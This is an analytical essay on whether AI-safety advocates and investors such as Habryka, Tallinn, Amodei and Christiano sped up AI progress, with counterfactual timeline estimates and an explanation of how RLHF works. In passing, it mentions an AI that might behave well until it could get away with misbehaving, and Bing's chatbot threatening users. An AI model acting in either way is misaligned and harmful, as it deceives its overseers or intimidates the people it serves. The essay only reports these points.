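Oliver Habryka did endorse it. He led the team behind LessWrong and ran the Lightcone Offices, a workspace in Berkeley for people trying to reduce the risk of human extinction. The offices opened in August 2021, cost $70,000 a month in rent, and attracted some 500 to 600 people, counting guests and partygoers. In January 2023 the team told the offices' members that the space would close in March. One member asked how building up the community could be harmful. Habryka answered on the offices' internal chat, added a list of worries he had written the previous October, and later published his answer and the list.

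The October list predates both ChatGPT and the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of effective altruism's biggest donors. Habryka wrote that one of the main effects of talking about alignment had been to get more people "really hyped about AGI" and interested in racing towards it. Knowing about the danger did not seem to make them hesitate. Altman's 2015 proposal to Musk to build AGI before Google did fits this description.

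Habryka observed that people worried about AGI were responsible for a very substantial fraction of the progress towards it. He inferred that the worry itself sped up progress, and that people who think about AGI all day are much better at advancing it than the average AI researcher. He also suggested that the community might just attract intelligent people who are open to weird ideas. He thought this explanation somewhat less likely, but did not say why.

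If these researchers would have gone into AI anyway, and been as good at it, then their worries about AI didn't speed up the field at all, even if they did half the work in it. One could test this by looking at how many equally able people who never came across the community ended up working on AGI, and how early. Habryka relied instead on his impression of people he knew.

By January he was blunter, writing that the community and its ideas had played "a pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He said he would feel better about a world in which none of them existed, though he was quite uncertain. It felt to him as if "we had a quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines". He also guessed that research on RLHF had removed an obstacle to commercial products and so drawn a lot of investment into AI. Christiano, by contrast, estimates the resulting speed-up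 at a few days.

Habryka used the first person plural when he admitted an effect. He gave no figure for how much he, the offices or LessWrong might have brought AGI forward, though readers soon argued about figures in the comments under his post.

He did write that he was worried that much of his own work had been bad for the world. His main example was making LessWrong look more respectable, which he feared had narrowed what people felt able to discuss there. He also thought his offices had entrenched a social hierarchy. Neither concern has much to do with the pace of AI. Ben Pace, who ran the offices with him, objected that Lightcone's efforts stood to benefit OpenAI and Anthropic, among other projects, but Pace's complaint was about their integrity.

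Confessions are usually credible because they reflect badly on the speaker. Habryka's did so less than it might seem, because saying that his friends changed the date of AGI also implies that they mattered a great deal. He suspected that some of his gloom came from feeling alienated as his surroundings grew more professional, and he noted that people in that position often find fancy rationalisations for preferring the old days. By January, FTX had given him another reason to be gloomy. He could still be right about the laboratories, but he was reporting a strong impression at a bad time.

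Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist who found the community at 15 through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story, describes the same mechanism more mildly in the TED AI Show episode. She says Yudkowsky argued that AI smarter than people is possible and will change the world, and that getting it right is extraordinarily difficult. In her account, many people believed the first claim but disregarded the second, and some decided to invest at once because AI was going to be so powerful. Piper calls this "kind of predictable" and says she feels "kind of sad" about it. She does not say how many of those investors would have invested in AI anyway.

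### Tallinn's investments

Investors can hardly deny funding AI companies, because other people keep records of it. The dispute is over what effect the money had. Jaan Tallinn has discussed this more openly than most, and he has both expressed regret and denied that his investments sped up AI.

Jaan Tallinn gave an interview in April 2023 for Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. He had put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups, including DeepMind and Anthropic, hoping to steer AI towards safety. He described his philosophy as "I want to displace money that doesn't care". He now thought that "Plan A failed", and he was disappointed that Anthropic and the other laboratories he had funded had not signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause.

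When Tallinn says "Plan A failed," he admits that he could not steer the laboratories. That could be true even if he had no effect on their pace. If his money displaced other people's dollar for dollar, it sped up nothing, and its only benefit would have been the influence over the companies that he says failed.

Tallinn came closer to admitting an effect when he spoke about the founding of Anthropic. He said it was great to have a lab focused on safety, but "on the other hand, this is proliferation". Semafor explains this to mean that another competitor might speed up development, though "proliferation" strictly means that more people have something, not that they get it sooner. Habryka made a similar complaint in January 2023, describing Anthropic as one more player in an arms race. Tallinn also said, in Anthropic's favor, that it could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but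 held it back to deal with safety concerns.

In 2025 a critic of Anthropic argued on LessWrong that its leading researchers had been "moderate accelerationists" from the start, and that the investors who backed them shared the blame. Tallinn replied in the comments that people often ask him why he invests in AI if he is so concerned about it. He wrote that they usually imply, incorrectly in his view, that AI would have come much more slowly without him. He argued that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money. He thought that in most alternative histories venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start, perhaps at a better valuation.

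Tallinn still called the criticism fair under functional decision theory, which roughly tells people to choose as though they were choosing for everyone who reasons as they do. His money may have been easy to replace, but Dustin Moskovitz had followed much the same policy, and if every investor of this type had refused, together they might have had an effect that none had alone. Wei Dai, who had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, doubted this reasoning. Dai had declined mostly to avoid signalling approval of the company, and suspected that people differ too much for one person's choice to be good evidence of another's.

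Tallinn is probably right that his cash made no difference, though he has an obvious interest in believing so. Even the critic accepted that by 2021 Anthropic could have raised a few hundred million dollars from ordinary investors. Tallinn's comparison with other companies founded by former OpenAI staff is weaker evidence, because some of them, such as Safe Superintelligence in 2024, raised money long after ChatGPT had made investors eager to fund AI.

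Safety-minded investors may also have sped up AI by helping Anthropic recruit, which is harder to dismiss than the speed-up Tallinn denied. He allowed that being able to point to investors who cared about safety might have helped the company hire its first staff, although he wasn't sure. An employee who started in 2021 wrote in the same discussion that they had joined to help AI go well for humanity. Such people may not have joined a company that looked like any other start-up. If some of them would otherwise have stayed out of AI, the investors' backing increased the number of people building advanced models.

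That employee said many of the factual claims in the critic's essay were wrong, and wrote, "I strongly disagree, and would have quit and spoken out years ago otherwise." The employee did not address in the reply whether Anthropic had sped up AI.

The same critic says that Holden Karnofsky, who had sat on OpenAI's board, advised Moskovitz to invest in Anthropic. According to another LessWrong user, Moskovitz earnestly believed that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier of AI. If so, he did not think his investment would speed up AI. Employees told the user that not advancing the frontier had never been an explicit commitment, though it might once have been a general aim.

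### Musk and Amodei

Elon Musk readily admits founding OpenAI because he thinks it was the right response to the danger of AI. In a clip on The TED AI Show, he says it is very important that AI arrives "in a good way", and that this is why "we created OpenAI".

In early 2023 Musk was planning another company to compete with OpenAI, because he thought ChatGPT was too "woke". Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #2*, part of a regular newsletter on AI, that Musk had once again panicked about AI and decided to do the worst possible thing. Mowshowitz pointed out that Musk had founded OpenAI to compete with Google and now meant to compete with OpenAI. He worried that each new rival makes the race more intense, and he begged anyone who could reach Musk to talk him out of it.

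Dario Amodei has expressed unease about who holds power over AI. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'* that he does not think a few AI leaders, himself included, should be in charge of the technology's future. He could hold that view whether he believed he had sped AI up a great deal or not at all.

For Amodei's effect on the pace of AI, one has to turn to what other people say he did.

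### The accusations

The fullest recent accusation is in henryaj's 2026 essay *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*. The writer, who joined effective altruism in about 2013, was responding to Dylan Matthews, a Vox journalist who regretted having dismissed the movement's fears about AI in 2015. In the essay, henryaj suggests that the people who were right about AI may have done more damage than those who were wrong, and compares them to virologists. Virologists were right that viruses could be extremely dangerous, but some of their experiments to make viruses more dangerous may have caused the COVID-19 pandemic.

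The essay charges that Christiano and Amodei, both early effective altruists, helped invent RLHF, without which language models would not have become useful assistants. It also charges that a small group of effective altruists worked out scaling laws, the regular relationship between the computing power used to train a model and how well the model performs. Companies could then spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model with some confidence about the result.

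henryaj concedes that the counterfactual is unknown and that "perhaps all this would have happened anyway". Against that, the essay cites the journalist Karen Hao's account of how OpenAI came to build GPT-3. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand of Nvidia's V100 chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them for one language model. Many of OpenAI's researchers doubted that it would work, and some wanted to scale up more gradually. Amodei insisted, and other leaders backed him.

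Hao's account is better evidence than most accusers offer, because it describes an alternative that people at OpenAI wanted. Without Amodei, the company might well have trained a smaller model first. The Anthropic employee who answered the critic in 2025 considers Hao an unreliable source on Anthropic, but this episode took place earlier, at OpenAI. A greater weakness is that the account covers only one company. A more cautious OpenAI would have delayed AGI only to the extent that other laboratories did not make the same progress in its place.

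In the essay, henryaj leans towards thinking that others would not have filled the gap. The essay compares Amodei and his colleagues with Leo Szilard, the physicist who realised that a nuclear chain reaction could power a bomb. Szilard at first kept the idea quiet and urged colleagues to do the same. He pressed the American government to build a bomb only when it appeared that Germany was building one. With language models, henryaj says, it is not obvious that anyone else was spending millions of dollars on training, or wanted to.

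That understates what others were doing. Google released a language model with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in 2019, and Microsoft announced one with 17 billion in February 2020. GPT-3 was about ten times larger than Microsoft's model, so OpenAI was clearly ahead, but the other companies were moving in the same direction.

The accusers disagree about whom to blame. The commenter on *What just happened* who remembered Yudkowsky crying says his institute did not make the world's situation significantly worse by trying to solve alignment, and blames Open Philanthropy for funding OpenAI. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one user said that if the movement's net impact has been negative, it is because of its effect on the timing of AI, and that members should be "crying mea culpa". Another thought that AI would have developed in much the same way without the safety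 movement. Neither forum user estimated when anything would otherwise have happened.

A few people agree that safety advocates helped speed up AI but don't blame them for it. One defender of the laboratories agreed that releasing GPT-3 had clearly accelerated timelines, but thought that the sooner GPT-3 and GPT-4 came out, the better. Another commenter said that it was worth having people concerned about risk at the frontier, even if they sped up progress somewhat, because otherwise less concerned people would do all the work.

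### Who admits what

The table sorts the main statements by what the speakers said about the pace of AI. Several statements fit more than one category.

| Speaker and date | Admits an act | Says AI came sooner as a result | Regrets | Accuses others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2021 | No | No | No | Yes, everyone who launched OpenAI |
| Berger, 2021 | No | Repeats Nielsen's view without endorsing it | No | No |
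| Habryka, 2022 and 2023 | Yes, building up the community | Yes, because of the community | Yes | Yes, including Anthropic |
| Mowshowitz, 2023 | No | No | No | Yes, Musk |
| Tallinn, 2023 | Yes, investing | Only as "proliferation" | Yes, that he failed to steer AI | Mildly, the laboratories |
| Tallinn, 2025 | Yes, investing | Denies it | No | No |
| Yudkowsky, 2025 | No | No | Yes, at the outcome | No |
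| Piper, 2025 | No | Implies it of Yudkowsky's warnings | Mildly | No |
| Musk, in the 2025 episode | Yes, founding OpenAI | No | No | No |
| henryaj, 2026 | Yes, as "we" | Suspects it, but calls the counterfactual unknown | Yes | Yes, Christiano and Amodei |

Only Habryka says outright that people like him changed AI timelines, and he is speaking for a community of thousands. Everyone else in the table either describes only what they did, blames someone, or hedges. That is partly because people can remember and check what they did, but not what would have happened otherwise, such as a different investor leading a funding round.

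Some people who might know more have reasons to keep quiet. In 2021 a researcher who had left OpenAI for DeepMind two years earlier wrote that people with inside experience and a negative impression of OpenAI felt constrained and conflicted about saying so in public. Any criticism from this researcher would look self-interested, because DeepMind was a competitor. Staff who stayed had to consider their jobs and colleagues. A shortage of admissions from inside the laboratories is therefore poor evidence that safety advocates there had little effect.

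## Estimates for the whole movement, from months to decades

Habryka never said how many years he meant by a "quite large" effect on AI timelines. When he and Ben Pace published their messages in 2023 as *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, a reader asked him in the comments. The reader had overheard part of a conversation at a workshop and thought Habryka meant more than a decade, rather than 6 to 48 months. The handful of short comments that followed seem to be the fullest attempt anyone has made to quantify the whole movement's effect on timelines.

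Habryka replied that an expected speedup of a decade seemed "quite extreme". He put the probability that people close to LessWrong's community had brought AGI forward by more than ten years at about 3%, but gave no central estimate. He added that he didn't regard early AGI as inevitable, so the details of who did what could matter quite a bit.

Another reader, who was "very angry" about what had happened, put the speed-up at around five years in expectation but didn't explain how they got that number. The estimate surprised a member of the team that had revived LessWrong, who had thought people believed the figure was 10 to 40 years. The largest figure in the exchange, 40 years, is one person's impression of what others thought, and nobody there argued for it.

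The reader who had asked the question also estimated that a world without the movement would reach AGI less than 48 months after ours, even if the movement had given AI a ten-year head start, which the reader doubted.

Habryka's 3% chance of a speed-up of more than a decade is compatible with almost any of these averages. If those speed-ups average 20 years, they add 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 years to the expected speed-up. The total is then about 1.6 years if the other 97% of cases average one year, and about five if they average four and a half. Habryka could agree with the angry reader, but only if he thought a speed-up of four or five years was typical. The cases above a decade would have to average more than 160 years to produce a five-year average by themselves.

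### Chips that gamers would have paid for

The questioner tried to reconstruct how anyone could estimate that the movement had sped up AI by a decade. In this account, people worried about alignment helped companies such as DeepMind start early, and those companies pursued AGI when most others wanted slightly better products. Their example made it respectable to spend millions of dollars training a general model, which would otherwise have looked like chasing science fiction. Their spending then brought forward the demand for better algorithms and chips.

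The questioner agreed that this had lost the world some time, but thought it explained an early start much better than an early finish. Without any safety movement, gamers would still have bought graphics cards, and other huge industries would still have paid for better chip manufacturing. Shops in 2023 would still have sold something like Nvidia's RTX 4090, a powerful gaming card, though probably with fewer of the circuits that speed up neural networks. As computing got cheaper, more people could have afforded to try a larger model, until one of them had a result good enough to show an investor. The questioner, who had played with fringe AI projects for fun before turning to safety research, thought they would almost certainly have noticed such a result in that world.

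The late-starting world would then catch up surprisingly fast. The questioner allowed for one or two extra generations of hardware, plus the time engineers need to build each system on the last, and estimated less than 48 months.

History supports some of this. Hinton's group trained the network that won ImageNet in 2012 on two gaming cards, so the first demonstration that convinced the industry ran on hardware whose development gamers had funded. But OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a supercomputer that Microsoft had built for it, and demand from gamers doesn't produce supercomputers. Someone has to decide to buy thousands of chips, connect them and use them for one model. Cheap gaming cards make it very likely that somebody would have discovered how well neural networks work, but it is less certain that anybody would soon have invested a fortune in the discovery.

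### How much of the work had to happen in order

According to the questioner, the late world would take as long as ours only if a surprisingly large share of progress came from ideas that have to be discovered in order, because each builds on the one before.

Suppose AGI needs both hardware that becomes cheap enough in 2030, no matter who works on AI, and some number of years of research that has to be done in sequence. AGI arrives when both are ready. The research starts in 2010 in our world, but would have started in 2020 without the movement.

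Suppose AGI requires hardware that arrives in 2030, and laboratories start the research in 2010 in our world but in 2020 in a second, late world. If the research takes 8 years, our laboratories finish it in 2018 and the late ones in 2028. Both then wait for the hardware and get AGI in 2030, so the ten-year head start saves no time. If the research takes 14 years, our laboratories finish in 2024 and still wait until 2030, but the late ones finish in 2034, so the head start brings AGI four years sooner. If the research takes 20 years, our laboratories finish in 2030, when the hardware arrives, and the late ones finish in 2040, so the head start saves the full ten years.

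| Years of research that people must do in order | Speed-up from a ten-year head start | Speed-up from a five-year head start |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 years | 0 years |
| 14 | 4 years | 0 years |
| 17 | 7 years | 2 years |
| 20 | 10 years | 5 years |

The estimate depends most on the amount of ordered research, which can change the speed-up from zero to ten years even with the same ten-year head start. In this example, the questioner's limit of 48 months is equivalent to assuming that such research takes less than 14 of the 20 years. The speed-up can't be longer than the head start, so anyone who attributes a 40-year speed-up to an early start alone has to believe that, without the movement, nobody would have opened a serious AGI laboratory until 2050.

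The example leaves out anything the movement did after the start. If the laboratories' own purchases brought the cheap hardware forward from 2032 to 2030, the movement sped up AI by two years even in the case where the research takes only eight years. The movement may also have sped up the research by supplying people. One of the hosts of the Lightcone Offices wrote under the announcement that a huge part of what the offices did was cause people to work at OpenAI and Anthropic. The offices opened after both companies had started, so the people who joined through them can only have affected how fast the companies progressed.

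On the ordered research, the questioner's impression was that AI had advanced mostly through people trying random things and through designs that new hardware made possible. Several designs might have performed about as well as the transformer. The years after 2017 fit this view fairly well, because GPT-3 was largely a much bigger version of a design Google had already published. They fit it less well if skills count as well as ideas. Engineers learned to train a model of that size by first training smaller ones, and a world that started later would have had to learn the same skills, though on better machines.

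### A year now for half a year later

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), an essay by the AI safety company Conjecture, argued that speeding up public progress towards AGI is obviously bad, at least for anyone who sees more than a 10% chance that unaligned AGI leads to catastrophe. Paul Christiano replied that faster progress now tends to mean slower progress later. He found it very plausible that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring AGI forward by only half a year.

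Christiano thought the world would later get back half of the year it seems to lose, because progress also depends on investors gradually committing more money, computing getting cheaper, new researchers finishing their training and companies building products. Impressive AI can speed all of these up, but by less than a year, because they take time of their own. He added that the half-year regained would make up for the year lost if time close to AGI is worth twice as much as time now, because safety research is more useful by then. He didn't think the gain was enough, and guessed that faster progress had been harmful on balance since about GPT-3.

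He also imagined that someone had built GPT-3 in 2010 instead of 2020. In that case, he thought, the world might have reached the AI of 2023 in about 2018, so the ten-year lead would have shrunk to five. Getting from GPT-3 to the AI of 2023 would have taken eight years instead of three, because the computers needed for large training runs would have been much more expensive.

If Christiano's reasoning is right, less than half of a ten-year head start from 2010 should be left when AGI arrives. He was halving the effect of one year's better-looking AI in 2023, when AI was already attracting heavy investment, and a head start from 2010 has had much longer to shrink. Halving ten years would give the angry reader's figure of five, but the match is probably a coincidence.

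Catch-up isn't automatic, though. An alignment researcher from DeepMind pointed out in the same debate what happens if AI improves in proportion to how good it already is. Write C for the capability of AI and k for its rate of growth:

dC/dt = kC, so C(t) = C₀e^(kt)

A discovery worth δ years of progress multiplies C by e^(kδ), which turns the curve into C₀e^(k(t+δ)). This is the old curve shifted δ years earlier, so every later milestone arrives δ years sooner and the lead does not shrink over time.

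The researcher was arguing against Conjecture, which had warned that small early advances compound into large ones. Conjecture's example was a discovery that draws an extra $2 billion into AI, which becomes about $12.4 billion after ten years of 20% annual growth. But the rest of the field grows too. If it was spending $20 billion at the start, the extra 10% put it about six months ahead of where it would have been. Conjecture was right that advances compound, but ten years later the field is still about six months ahead.

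Whether the lead lasts or shrinks depends on how much of AI's growth comes from AI itself and how much comes from developments whose timing doesn't depend on AI, such as cheaper chips. A little evidence favours a lasting lead. A researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the pace of AI progress, described unpublished work that compared two crude models. In one, progress follows a trend that depends only on the date, so a breakthrough today has almost no bearing on where the technology will be in ten years, and any lead disappears. In the other, advances come at random and add up, so a lead persists. The group's data on AI and other technologies looked more like the second model, because progress did not seem to slow after a large advance.

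The researcher called this work "super preliminary", with a small dataset and no rigorous statistics. It also covers single advances in fields where people were already working, not laboratories that open ten years late. The evidence is a reason not to assume that nearly all of a head start vanishes, but it isn't enough to determine how much does.

### The case for a longer speed-up

Conjecture replied to Christiano that he was treating the current kind of AI as inevitable. Researchers might have concentrated on symbolic AI, in which programs follow explicit rules, or on splitting problems among many small networks. Science doesn't always take the best route, and Conjecture thinks GPT-2 and GPT-3 settled the field's direction by drawing attention to scale. Without them, the world could now be very different.

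OpenAI built both models. If OpenAI would not have existed without safety advocates, and nobody else would have made the same bet, then a world without the movement might have spent many years on methods that lead to AGI slowly. The shortage of willing funders around 2010 makes this more believable. A manager at an ordinary technology company would also have struggled to justify spending millions of dollars on a model with no particular use. In that case, both of the questioner's conditions for a large speed-up would hold: the head start would be long, and the world without the movement would still have most of the ideas left to discover.

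The falling price of computing limits how long such a detour could last. When the LessWrong team member mentioned 10 to 40 years, someone replied that, unless hardware progress stopped, they saw no argument for more than about five, because computing would become so cheap that somebody would try the methods of 2023 within a decade.

The falling price of computing makes it much easier to believe that the movement sped up AI by ten years than by forty. Suppose the price halves every three years. A training run that cost $100 million in 2023 would cost about $10 million in 2033, which a single rich enthusiast could pay, and about $10,000 in 2063. A speedup of 40 years would mean that, without the movement, everyone in the world would have ignored the experiment until it cost that little. After only ten years, the experiment would still be expensive enough to need a backer with unusual opinions.

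This limit applies to the AI of 2023, not to AGI. If AGI needs discoveries that nobody has made yet, the late world also has to make them, and cheap computing might or might not speed that up.

### The researchers who were already there

One commenter answered the large estimates by listing people who would have worked on AI without LessWrong: Ilya Sutskever, Alex Graves, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Demis Hassabis. This is hard to dispute as a statement about their careers. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio were all working on neural networks by the end of the 1980s, about twenty years before LessWrong started. In 1997, Schmidhuber's group published the LSTM, a network that later dominated machine translation and speech recognition. Graves was one of Schmidhuber's students.

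The list is strong evidence about ideas. If these people would have produced the same results anyway, deep learning would have arrived at roughly the same time without the movement, and the ordered research in the example above would have started on time. Only the companies aiming at AGI would have started late. The speed-up would then be much smaller than the head start.

It is weaker evidence about money. Hinton worked on neural networks for decades with small budgets, and the main change after 2012 was how much companies would spend. Sutskever left Google to help found OpenAI. Otherwise he would presumably have stayed and done excellent research, but it is less clear whether Google would have let him train something like GPT-3 by 2020. Hassabis would certainly have worked on AI, but he needed someone to pay for DeepMind.

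The length of the head start also depends on which companies one credits to the movement. One reader of the Lightcone announcement accepted Habryka's claim for Anthropic but wanted more evidence for OpenAI and DeepMind. This reader was not persuaded that OpenAI owed its existence to the movement just because important people had talked at effective altruist events. If the movement was necessary only for Anthropic, its head start dates from 2021. By then OpenAI had already released GPT-3 and other companies were training large models, so the movement could not have sped up AI by several years.

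Someone else guessed that Anthropic had sped up AI by three to five months, mainly because its competition had probably led OpenAI to release both ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier. The person who replied disagreed on several points. Three to five months is near the bottom of the range discussed for the whole movement, and even that figure assumes that releasing a model early brings AGI forward by most of the same amount of time.

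### A world that looks much the same

Nobody seems to have published a new figure for the whole movement in 2025 or 2026, though people still argue about its effect. When Dylan Matthews apologised in 2026 for having dismissed the fear of AI, a sceptic replied that AI would probably have developed in much the same way without the safety movement, which implies a speed-up close to zero.

The sceptic, who admitted to knowing little about the field, pointed out that *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* had made the idea of dangerous machine intelligence familiar long before most people had heard of AI safety. AI companies also have commercial reasons to learn how their models work and make them reliable. Governments might have become interested in AI anyway once they saw what language models could do.

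Most of this is about whether safety advocates made AI safer, and a movement can fail at that while still making AI arrive sooner. Another participant made the same point and thought the stronger criticism was that early safety work had made the race between the leading companies start earlier, go faster and become more intense, but hadn't looked into the history enough to say whether that was true. A third thought it at least plausible that years among effective altruists and rationalists had led Anthropic's founders to take AI seriously enough to start a company.

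The point about films is relevant to speed, because Altman and Musk could have got their fears from films. But such fears rarely lead anyone to start or fund a company. Hundreds of millions of people had seen *The Terminator* by 2010, and DeepMind still struggled to find its first investor. For the speed-up to be zero, either someone other than Thiel would have had to invest soon, or the years DeepMind lost without him would have had to make no difference in the end. The questioner's argument about hardware makes the second quite possible, but the point about films supports neither.

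## Paul Christiano's estimate for RLHF of a few days

Paul Christiano guesses that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, which was largely on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), brought powerful AI forward by a few days. His estimate is much narrower in scope than those for the whole movement, which cover thousands of people over two decades. His critics think RLHF sped up AI far more than that, because OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT.

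### How ratings train a model

After its first training, a language model only continues text. If you ask it for a recipe, it may write a list of other people's requests for recipes, because the web has many of those. OpenAI corrected this in three steps.

First, people write good answers to several thousand prompts, and the developers train the model to imitate those answers. This step is called supervised fine-tuning, or imitation learning, and a developer can stop there.

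Next, the model writes several answers to each of many new prompts, and people rank them. The developers use these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. They adjust the scores to fit the rankings by this rule:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If two answers have the same score, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is 50%. If the first scores one point higher, the chance is 73%.

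Finally, the main model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used one called PPO. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting point makes the model less likely to produce nonsense that happens to score well.

The reward model makes RLHF affordable, because people rank tens of thousands of answers and it can then score millions. RLHF also trains the language model on its own mistakes, since the rankings include the bad answers it tends to write, while imitation gives it only good answers to copy. Much of the later argument was about how much this difference is worth to a company selling a chatbot.

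### Why safety researchers developed it

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, says he had written about RLHF since 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people judge its actions by their likely consequences and train it to act in ways they judge highly. He expected this to fail eventually, because consequences are hard to judge and an AI might behave well until it could get away with behaving badly. He was mainly interested in improvements, such as having AI systems help people judge. But most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had no interest in improving it.

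When Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered a demonstration with feedback generated by a program. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing. The resulting paper, written with researchers at DeepMind, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons. Computer scientists outside AI safety had already trained simpler programs on people's ratings for years, but OpenAI and DeepMind showed that the idea could work with modern neural networks and a practical amount of human effort.

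Applying RLHF to language models took longer. A prototype in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined that year and was keener on language models, started a larger team in 2018 and finished its first RLHF project in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team and published a follow-up that seemed ready for use in products. Ryan Lowe led the effort to apply it, which produced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Christiano left at the start of 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT was released.

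### The footnote and its arithmetic

Christiano published his defence in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. He added the estimate much later, in a footnote, because people had read the post so differently. He "would wildly guess" that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI, but not the top 10. He guesses that he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent from 2017 to 2020 and perhaps shortened the time to powerful AI by a few days.

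The sum is right. Taking 0.3% as "a few tenths":

0.003 × 4 years × 365 days = 4.4 days

A share of 0.2% gives about three days, and 0.5% gives just over a week. Even 0.3% is a large share for one person. If the field had 10,000 researchers in those years, the average one contributed 0.01%, so Christiano is crediting himself with thirty times the average. If each of the top 100 researchers had as much effect as he did, together they would account for 30% of progress, which is high but possible.

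Christiano's estimate of a few days covers his work on both RLHF and training early language models, so by his reckoning his RLHF work alone accounts for less than that. The estimate leaves out what Irving, Lowe and others did, and it counts only progress from 2017 to 2020. If RLHF sped up AI mainly by making ChatGPT a success, most of the effect came in 2023 and later, through the money and recruits that ChatGPT attracted, and the estimate doesn't include it. Christiano considers this possibility in the footnote and writes that bringing forward a "ChatGPT-style wakeup" by a week would not be a major harm. That is also a guess, and it depends on how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success.

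### A small part of a large field

Christiano's most general reason for a low figure is that safety researchers are a small fraction of the people in AI and are not trying to speed it up. A commenter under Conjecture's essay, apparently Christiano, turned this into a rough formula. If safety researchers make up a fraction A of the field, and each speeds up AI by a fraction B of what they would have achieved by working directly on speeding it up, together they add A × B to the rate of progress. The commenter guessed 1% to 10% for A, depending on how broadly one defines safety work, and 10% for B. Many safety advocates seem to put B near 100%, and some seem to think good alignment work speeds up AI about ten times as much as direct work would.

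| Value of B | Extra progress, for A from 1% to 10% | Time gained per year of work |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% to 1% | 0.4 to 4 days |
| 100% | 1% to 10% | 4 to 37 days |
| 1,000% | 10% to 100% | 37 days to a year |

The last column assumes that progress is proportional to effort, which overstates the gain. The commenter also thought that research accounts for less than 30% of what shortens timelines, which would cut every figure in the column by more than two thirds.

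The disagreement is therefore nearly all about B, and RLHF is the best available test of it. A value of ten seems absurdly high for typical safety research, most of which nobody has put into a product. But if the fastest-growing consumer application in history would have remained a curiosity without RLHF, a few such projects could raise the average a lot.

### Habryka's objection

Oliver Habryka said he was "very confused" by Christiano's view that RLHF mattered little commercially. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3, which few people outside the industry had used, and ChatGPT, and that it had removed an obstacle to selling chatbots. He also did not accept that others were about to do the same. He said a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT without any other capabilities-focused lab setting up RLHF, except Anthropic, which he discounted because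 many of its staff came from OpenAI. The gap was actually two and a half years, which strengthens his point.

DeepMind is a partial exception. In September 2022 it published Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. But Irving was a senior author, so Sparrow is weak evidence that a group with no link to OpenAI's safety team would have trained a chatbot this way.

Christiano replied that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and would obviously have done RLHF or something equally good. Habryka objected that Schulman also cared about safety and might have left RLHF alone if Christiano had told him forcefully that it would help sell AI. Christiano doubted this, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

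Christiano credited ChatGPT's success to OpenAI training it to talk directly to ordinary users, making it easy to try, and releasing it when the public had no idea how good language models had become. He thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had used only supervised training on good dialogues, without RLHF. Habryka thought such data would have been much harder to produce and would have given OpenAI less control over the chatbot, including over whether it said anything scandalous, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano thought their biggest problem was that the models behind them were far weaker.

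### What the models of 2022 and 2023 show

In OpenAI's own tests from early 2022, raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This is weaker evidence for Habryka than it seems, because the original GPT-3 had no training in following instructions, so the comparison measures the benefit of all three training steps together. Raters also preferred RLHF to the supervised step alone, which is the relevant comparison, but by less. Christiano agreed that supervised fine-tuning is worse and disputed only whether customers would have cared.

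Two later OpenAI models allow a closer comparison because both started from the same improved base model, usually called GPT-3.5. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002, available from about March 2022, with supervised fine-tuning, and text-davinci-003, released that November, with RLHF. Christiano had seen head-to-head comparisons suggesting a real but modest difference between them. A commenter on his post who used OpenAI's models most days wrote that the big jump in quality had come earlier, between the original GPT-3 and 002. Another user had run several small Turing tests on 002, with poor results, and found ChatGPT much better at dialogue on the day it came out.

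This evidence favours Christiano, but it is weaker than it looks because the supervised training of 002 included copying model answers that human reviewers had rated highest. Some people would call that a form of RLHF, and one commenter wondered whether some of those answers came from models that OpenAI had already trained with reinforcement learning. If so, the safety team's work had already contributed to 002, and an equivalent model developed without RLHF research might have been worse.

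We can't settle the matter from the public's reaction either, because OpenAI released 003 only days before ChatGPT. Within a week it had changed the training, put the model in a chat window and made it free. If 003 had been on sale for six months without attracting much attention, the chat window would deserve most of the credit.

Commenters also brought up Character.AI, a start-up whose users talk to invented personalities. People were impressed with it, and it seemed to rely on prompts and fine-tuning with role-play dialogue. If so, it was a popular chatbot built without RLHF, but nobody in the discussion knew how the company had trained its models.

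In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, which sometimes called itself Sydney. It threatened some users and told a New York Times journalist that it loved him. The writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took this as the missing experiment, showing that the next best method gave an "economically unviable" result. He predicted that Microsoft would have to fix it with RLHF, and said he would bet that a version with only more supervised training would still fail far worse than ChatGPT.

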